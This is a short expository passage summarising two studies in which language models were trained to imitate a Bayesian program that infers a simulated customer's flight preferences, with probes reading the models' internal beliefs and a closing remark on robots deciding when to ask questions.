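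Language models do not automatically combine evidence well over several rounds. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) adapted the flight task so that the assistant sees which flights a simulated customer chooses, but the customer does not describe them. After five rounds, three small models from 2024 picked the customer's preferred flight only 37 or 38 percent of the time, while a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly picked it 81 percent of the time.

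Qiu and colleagues then trained the same models to imitate the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its early mistakes, which raised the models' accuracy to between 68 and 76 percent. Training on the customer's true choices raised it only to between 53 and 62 percent. The program's guesses show what an assistant should recommend while it is still uncertain, whereas the true choices depend on information it does not have yet.

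In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) read an approximate belief about the customer's weights from the middle layers of one of these models. The model trained on Bayesian recommendations agreed with the exact program 84 percent of the time, and the one trained on true choices 69 percent. When the researchers copied the first model's belief into the second, the second agreed with the program more often, but still less often than the first. The second model had learned a less accurate belief and also used its belief less well.

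A robot could use such a belief to decide when to ask a question. But in both studies, the evidence was a choice among three listed flights, so the assistant could see every rejected option. When a user says "be careful", the robot would first have to work out what else they might have said.
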